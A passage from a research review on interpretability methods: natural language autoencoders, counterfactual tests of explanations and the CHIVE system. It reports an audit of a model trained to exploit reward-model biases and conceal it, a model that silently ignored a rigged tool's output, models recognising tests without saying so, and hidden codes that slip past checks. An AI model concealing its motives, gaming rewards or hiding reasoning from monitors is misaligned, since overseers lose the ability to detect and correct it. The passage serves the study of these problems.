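NLAs helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations referred to the user as Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

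In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of the model's internal features supported this. But an explanation like "already has the answer 491" does not show whether the model added the numbers, used a table or combined many heuristics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that NLAs describe what an activation represents but can't currently show which algorithm the model runs.

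For a more systematic test, they used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of these models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the Haiku model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. Another Claude model then investigated the Haiku model, and succeeded if it found that the odd behaviours all came from exploiting known biases of reward models.

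Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Features from a sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

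The researchers made the NLA from copies of the model with the hidden motive, so the verbaliser's weights already contained information from the fictional study. Its mentions of reward-model bias may therefore have come partly from those weights and not only from the activation. They would be useful to an auditor either way, but they're weaker evidence about what the activation contained. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

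Anthropic also uses NLAs to estimate how often a model recognises that it is being tested without writing so. The explanations showed signs of this recognition on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure changed as expected when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. The measure may therefore track something real without showing that the model believes it is being tested.

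### The same kind of score as a prompt search

Prompt searches and NLAs both score a text by what another model can do with it. iPrompt keeps "Add the inputs" if it makes the scorer more likely to give the right sums. NLA training favours an explanation if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. A true text will often help with either task, but neither score requires the text to be true.

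Both methods also need something besides their score to keep the text readable. Some early NLA runs without the warm start began producing garbled text while the FVE went up, just as AutoPrompt's search finds gibberish that scores well. The warm start provides a fluent starting point, and the penalty for moving away from it works like the prior in *BayesPrompt*.

The verbaliser could hide a code for the reconstructor in text that looks readable. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, reordered their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

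A higher reconstruction score does not always make the text more useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B over 500 rounds of training. One test was whether an explanation named a plausible technique for the maths problem the model was solving, and another was whether the explanations revealed when a book had been written. Results on both tests improved greatly in the first 100 rounds and then declined, although the reconstruction kept improving. Cho and colleagues had found a similar gap between a prompt's likelihood on its training examples and its accuracy on new ones.

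NLAs have an important advantage over prompts. A prompt's score may not distinguish a model that adds from one that looks up the answers in a table. But the two models would presumably have different activations, so an NLA could in principle describe them differently, though its descriptions might be wrong.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstructor only needs the text to identify the activation. Their example is an explanation that a state "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to identify the activation, the claim about softening bad news doesn't improve the reconstruction score. Deleting that claim, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not make the reconstruction worse. An intervention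 could distinguish these explanations, because they imply different effects on the model's output.

The example is idealised, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, since changing the words usually changes the reconstruction at least a little. They argue that the score improves when a change moves the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not the new claim is true. A good score therefore can't guarantee a true explanation, though the example doesn't show how often the explanations are false.

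*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well the score separates true and false claims, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor turned the NLA's explanation and up to eight alternatives into activations. The explanation won a comparison if its reconstruction was closer to the model's real activation than the alternative's was.

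The right explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against copies of itself with one, two or four claims falsified, where guessing would give 50%. It won 60.2% against copies with a single false claim, and the margin of error included 50%.

In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright", which left eight other claims intact. Denamganaï measured how much various changes increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation:

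| Replacement for the explanation | Average increase in the angle |
|---|---|
| One false claim | 0.06° |
| A light paraphrase with the same meaning | 1.78° |
| The explanation of another conversation | 23.86° |

The score therefore penalised a harmless rewording far more than a false claim in nearly the same words. A change of 0.06° is tiny compared with the angle of about 22° that already separated the reconstruction from the real activation.

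For this test, Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's own explanations were true, but NLAs often invent details. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 0.5. The assumption also means the test can't measure how often NLA explanations are right. The test does show that the reconstruction score is a poor way to check a particular claim, at least for this NLA. All the claims were about the conversation, so claims about the model's plans remain untested.

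### Checking explanations claim by claim

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) had already reached a similar conclusion in July with a larger set of 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. Dingeto changed each claim to a false alternative and counted the original claim as "grounded" if the change made the reconstruction noticeably worse.

Only about 2% of the claims were grounded, although the explanations as a whole allowed good reconstructions. The reconstructions stayed good when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations but got much worse when the content words were hidden, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general topic. A probe also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the topic, so the activations may not have contained many of the details for the verbaliser to extract.

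The 2% is the share of claims the method detected as grounded, not the share that were true. A true claim can be ungrounded if the reconstructor does not use it. The 2% is a lower bound on the share of grounded claims, because the method often misses them. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the method detected that topic only 28% of the time.

Dingeto also trained NLAs on small models that read artificial stories and market scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. All five runs with standard training developed private codes. For example, a verbaliser might write "mirror" whenever the story contains a lamp. A reconstructor trained with it can learn to read "mirror" as "lamp", so the false word still produces a good reconstruction. Dingeto exposed the codes by switching to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser. The coded words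 then lost most of their effect, while true claims kept theirs.

The toy models show that the training objective allows a private code to develop, but they don't show that full-size NLAs use one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes, and Denamganaï found that rewriting an explanation in another model's words usually did little damage.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the NLA. A researcher chooses some content in advance, such as which objects are in a story, and trains the model so that simple probes can read this content from its activations. The training minimises

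$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$$

Here the first term is the model's usual loss for predicting text, the second is the probes' loss on the chosen content, and w is the weight given to the probes. In the toy models, new NLAs then stated the chosen content almost perfectly and without codes, and the models' text prediction hardly got worse.

RECAP only partly succeeded on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. New probes could read the chosen words reliably, but a new verbaliser stated them correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. The probes were more useful as a check on the verbaliser. When Dingeto altered explanations to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, a probe ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time. On a model trained without RECAP, the figure was 51%, about the same as guessing.

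However, RECAP lacks much of what makes NLAs attractive. An auditor needs to be able to retrain the model and, as with an ordinary probe, has to know in advance what to look for, so RECAP would be little help in finding a hidden motive that nobody suspected.

### Fewer false claims

Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom also worked on the original NLA paper, are trying to reduce confabulation directly. They published several extensions to NLAs in November 2026. Their verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of the activations at earlier tokens. For the last 50 rounds of training, it also receives a reward for accuracy, which Claude Opus 4.8 scores from 1 to 9 by comparing each explanation with the text so far and with several possible continuations.

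This short period of supervision made the claims substantially more accurate and did little harm to other abilities. The main exception was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the model's activations.

With supervision throughout training, the verbaliser learned to avoid errors by being vague. For example, one text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA with constant supervision described an "academic event or presentation" in a "likely university setting", which is less likely to be wrong but much less informative. The judge's instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements, but evidently this was not enough to prevent them.

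The judge also had to ignore any claim it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state. The extra training therefore rewards accurate statements about the text, and it is unknown whether this makes statements about the model's plans or beliefs more accurate. The extensions brought no clear improvement on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. This is consistent with CHIVE, a comparison in which NLAs did not help predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

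Bazzani and Mossing provide evidence that NLA explanations contain information that is hard to get by asking the model. Qwen3-8B usually guessed a writer's native language or a book's period better when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The much stronger Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so for these questions a stronger model reading the text could replace the NLA.

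A model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a model's outputs may therefore reveal less in future, which is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates more on monitoring activations. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

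## Which explanations predict what a model does when its input changes?

An explanation has *counterfactual simulatability* if reading it helps an observer predict more accurately what a model will do when its input changes. This test works for any explanation, including prompts found by search and the text that NLAs produce. The scores that guide prompt searches and NLA training can't show which of these two kinds of text explains a model better.

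The test checks only outputs, so a model that looks up sums in a table could pass as one that adds. But it is stricter than matching the outputs in a dataset, because explanations that fit the dataset equally well can predict different outputs for new inputs.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this test to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, that answer is correct, but the explanation failed to predict it.

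An explanation's *precision* is the share of new questions on which the observer's prediction matches the model's answer, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Its *generality* is higher when those questions are more varied. Precision was 77% to 84% when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their answers to yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and 85% to 93% when they explained their choices between two replies to a post. In one case, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly is not hard to find there.

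Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02, compared with about 0.38 between different raters' plausibility judgments). This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using human ratings to judge faithfulness.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, however, because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well an observer would do without the explanation. If a model usually answers correctly, anyone who knows the right answers can predict its outputs fairly well.

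### The normalised gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add this comparison. Their observers are language models that see the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. Each makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If the two accuracies are A₀ and A₁, the normalised gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

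This is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation achieves. It is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it leaves accuracy unchanged, and negative if it lowers accuracy. Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% or from 90% to 95% counts as a gain of 0.5, because both halve the errors.

For Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 71.18% to 81.44%, which is 10.26 of the 28.82 points it could have risen, a gain of 35.6%. In a smaller check on three of the seven datasets, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 80.5%, a gain of 27.4%. Two other wordings of the prompt gave gains of 26.3% and 29.9% on the same datasets, so the wording made little difference.

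Most of the datasets are tables that Mayne and colleagues turned into short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may soon resign. The model answers yes or no and explains why. The changed input is usually another real case that differs in one or two features, so that the patients described are medically plausible. The study covers 18 models, 7,000 pairs of cases and five observers.

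Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.2 reached 34.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 28.4%.

These gains could mean that models know how they make decisions. Or any sensible explanation might help, because it tells the observer which features are likely to matter. To separate these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer:

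| Model family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of self-knowledge. But about nine tenths of the gain remained after the swap, so most of it can't depend on knowledge that only the model has.

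Some of the gain also comes from correcting a bias in the observers. Without explanations, they predicted far too often that the answer would change. Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations lowered this to 20.4%. The two most accurate observers gained about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

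Some explanations are bad, which the averages don't show. Depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation in about 6% to 15% of cases, though some of them might have been wrong without it too. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. On these dilemmas, every Gemma model's explanations made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

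No explanation could have achieved a gain of 100%, because a model sometimes gives different answers when asked the same question again. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have reached 77.8%. The main results also cover only questions with two possible answers, and mostly cases with a handful of clearly labelled features, whereas an ordinary conversation has far more features that could affect the answer.

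### Fluent explanations and useful ones

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used the same comparison for several kinds of explanation. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Some of the explanations came from a method that changes parts of the passage to find out which ones influence the answer most. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

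| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The influential evidence, fluently rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential words, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

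The fluent version did much worse than a template that just quoted a sentence. So a search for auto-prompts that rewards fluency may not reward anything that helps a reader predict what the model will do.

The step-by-step reasoning helped partly because it gave information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions about the other two models by 18.2 points on average. In one example, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning already stated that the passage doesn't mention this office, so the observer could tell that the model would decline to answer.

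Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' short explanations were more useful than their step-by-step reasoning, which was about five times as long. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two. How much an explanation helps therefore depends on the questions as well as the explanation, and a fair comparison has to use the same questions for both types of explanation.

### CHIVE

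A harder test uses behaviour that nobody planned. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that finds odd behaviour and looks for its causes:

1. *Sample.* Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is. Behaviour that scores at least 3 out of 5 and appears in at least 30% of responses goes on to the next step. Claude also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
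3. *Investigate.* An agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects new responses to each. Another model answers the yes-or-no question for every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after each edit.
4. *Verify.* A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, from 1 to 10. The evaluation keeps only investigations that score at least 8.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B explained the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically by treating "max" as the upper limit. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

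The agent also tried other edits. An edit can supply a *true* claim (that it changes the behaviour) if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and a *false* claim if it moves the rate by at most 15. CHIVE discards results in between, so that chance variation rarely decides a label. Applied to this investigation, the thresholds give:

| Edit | Responses with the error | Change in points | Claim |
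|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename both to "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 | true |
| Rename only "max" to "a" | 17% | 70 | true |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% | 43 | discarded |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 | discarded |
| Add a comment explaining what the two numbers do | 73% | 13 | false |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% | 7 | false |

Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. The false ones are hard to spot because the agent thought each of those edits was worth trying. A reader might well expect that a comment explaining the code would prevent the error.

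The evaluation uses only the measured effects of the edits, because many of the agent's explanations may be incomplete or partly wrong. Filters then remove claims that have vague mechanisms, results that fail to repeat, or edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims.

### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to compare activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders. An observer read the conversation and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. When given a tool, the observer could also make up to five requests for information about the model's activations.

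The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for Gemma with three different observers:

| Information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
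| With an NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

Gemini did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone, and it did much worse with two of them. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. It also didn't change without the filters or with more requests per claim. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, NLAs or both, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

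The tools usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed, but hardly ever connected them explicitly. In a sample of 479 true claims, the NLA's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only three (0.6%). Weaker hints were common, but they also appeared for many false claims and added almost nothing to what the observer could learn from the conversation alone.

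The observers used the information. With the NLA, Claude Opus 4.8 was more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The observer made one of its mistakes on a task where a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from elsewhere in the prompt, where it was the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the observer concluded that changing the default would not affect Gemma's answer. Without the descriptions, it had noticed the default and predicted correctly.

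### Why the tools did better in earlier tests

In the previous section, an NLA helped an investigator find the hidden motive of a specially trained Claude model. Karvonen and colleagues think such tests are easier for these tools than explaining ordinary behaviour. Training on a narrow set of documents can leave obvious signs in a model's activations, as the title of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also indicates. An auditor can look for concepts that are active but appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often a word or phrase in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which one matters.

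The comparison also excluded activation patching and every other method that changes the model or its input. Changing the prompt would have given the observer the answer, and changing the activations could have nearly done so. The result applies only to tools that read activations without changing them. The highest possible score is also unclear, because some effects of an edit may be impossible to predict without running it.

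The choice of behaviour may also favour reading the conversation. CHIVE finds causes by editing prompts, so its claims are about causes visible in the text. A tool for reading activations would be most useful when an auditor suspects that a model has recognised a test without writing that it has, because the auditor may then have no clean edit to try. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limit but consider failure on the easier cases a bad sign for the harder ones.

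Supporters of these tools often argue that their main use is to suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the NLA had supplied the explanation, including the answers in Russian and the planned rhyme. They described each behaviour without its cause and had two older Claude models list five possible causes, ten times each. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten lists.

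There were only four cases, and the descriptions may have contained hints because the researchers knew the causes when they wrote them. Even so, if a model can guess the right cause without the tool, the tool is useful only for picking that cause out from the other guesses. The comparison on CHIVE's claims tested much the same skill.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. On new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's score.

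The training also helped with a different kind of question. In one test, a user describes a quarrel and says who they think was at fault, and the model agrees. The model then has to say whether it would have answered differently without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model ranked the cases better than before but still rarely said yes.

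This skill doesn't seem to require self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations, but on a different task and without this training.

Explanations in the models' own words were less helpful. Before training, neither model's explanations helped observers judge CHIVE's claims. After the models were trained on the agent's explanations, their own explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Mayne and colleagues probably got a positive result because their inputs were short lists of patient features, while CHIVE's were long, messy conversations.

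*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards a model when its explanation and behaviour agree. The model describes how it handles a type of request, such as one that encourages hate speech, and separately responds to an actual request of that type. Training can change either the description or the behaviour. Changing the descriptions raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Changing the behaviour lowered the failure rate on a test with harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%.

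A description can predict behaviour well even if the behaviour is bad. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but a user who knew it could predict when the model would refuse too much or too little.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested a simpler kind of explanation. A model labelled the sentiment of a short text and named the most important word, and the researchers checked whether hiding that word changed the label. For a model with 13 billion weights, the label changed 14.0% of the time. The researchers then trained the model on words they had found by hiding each one in turn and measuring the effect, which raised the figure to 25.5%. The test is harsh, because a text like "I loved it,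 a wonderful film" stays positive when either "loved" or "wonderful" is hidden.

### A test for an auto-prompt

The same method could show whether an auto-prompt explains a model. Suppose a company uses a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a search over its labels returns "Does the reviewer like the film?" A second candidate, "Is the last sentence favourable?", fits the labels almost as well, because many reviewers end with their verdict. The test would go as follows:

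1. Collect the classifier's own labels, including its mistakes, and not human labels. Search for prompts on some of the reviews and set the rest aside.
2. Edit the reviews that were set aside, changing one thing at a time. Include edits for which the two prompts imply different labels, and some by a person who hasn't seen either prompt.
3. Show an observer each original review, its label and the edited version. Have it predict the new label with no explanation, with the found prompt and with the rival. The observer can be a person or a model, but not the classifier itself, since that could amount to running the edit.
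4. Run the classifier on the edited reviews. If it is a language model, each one needs a fresh conversation, because the original answer could influence the new one, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out.
5. Calculate the normalised gain for each prompt.

Take the review "The plot drags in places. I loved it.", which the classifier labels positive. The results of four edits might be:

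| Edit | No explanation | "Does the reviewer like the film?" | "Is the last sentence favourable?" | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change "loved" to "hated" | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| Change "drags in places" to "races along" | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| Swap the two sentences | positive | positive | negative | negative |
| Add "The cinema was freezing." at the end | positive | positive | negative | negative |

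The first two edits can't separate the prompts. The other two suggest that the classifier relies on the last sentence.

Suppose that over 200 edited reviews, the observer is right 140 times with no explanation, 146 times with the found prompt and 182 times with the rival. The found prompt's gain is 6 / 60, or 10%, and the rival's is 42 / 60, or 70%. Chance could easily explain 6 extra correct predictions, but not 42. The rival is the better explanation of the classifier even though the search ranked it second.

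A correct prompt can have a low gain. If the classifier judges whether the reviewer liked the film, for example, most observers would assume so anyway, and the prompt would hardly help them. The accuracies therefore need to be reported along with the gain. Calling the labels "A" and "B" could also help, because observers would then have fewer clues without the prompt.

The choice of edits also matters, because Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped less as the new case differed more from the original. A company that wants to know how its classifier treats ordinary reviews should use edits that still read like ordinary reviews, while an auditor looking for weaknesses might choose more unusual ones. The test could also compare the explanation with an irrelevant prompt of the same length, the control described earlier in the report.

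Explanations need to be tested on edited inputs because agreement on ordinary inputs can be misleading. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared language models on judging whether one text follows from another. Carefully structured system prompts made the models' outputs more alike, but the models still relied on different parts of the input. A model that imitates the classifier when given the found prompt could likewise be responding to different words from the classifier.

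### The closest published tests

No published study appears to have run this whole test on automatically found prompts. Singh and colleagues judged iPrompt's results by keywords, human ratings and accuracy on other models. Hu and colleagues came closer by trying their recovered prompts on a different task, but did not check whether a reader of a prompt can predict the effect of an edit.

The closest match, *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025), uses written rules that don't come from a prompt search. The rules describe how models label requests as harmful or harmless. The method first explains individual decisions, for example that a request is harmful because it mentions cutting off heads, despite being about cooking fish, and then merges these explanations into general rules.

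Gajcin and colleagues measured how often the rules agreed with the models' own decisions and compared the results with those of a rival method. For Granite Guardian, the rules agreed with 71% to 98% of decisions, depending on the dataset. For Llama Guard, agreement was as low as 57% on one dataset, where the rival method reached 68%. The researchers also tested how robust the rules were to changes in the texts. In a separate user study, the rules only marginally improved people's understanding of the model.

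Explanations that a computer can run also closely matched the models they explained in one study. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried medical prediction models and wrote a simpler substitute for each. On test inputs, the substitutes accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the original models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's substitutes. Such a substitute gives a specific prediction for any new patient without anyone having to interpret it. An observer who reads "Does the reviewer like the film?", however, has to decide what counts as liking a film, and may label a review differently from the classifier.
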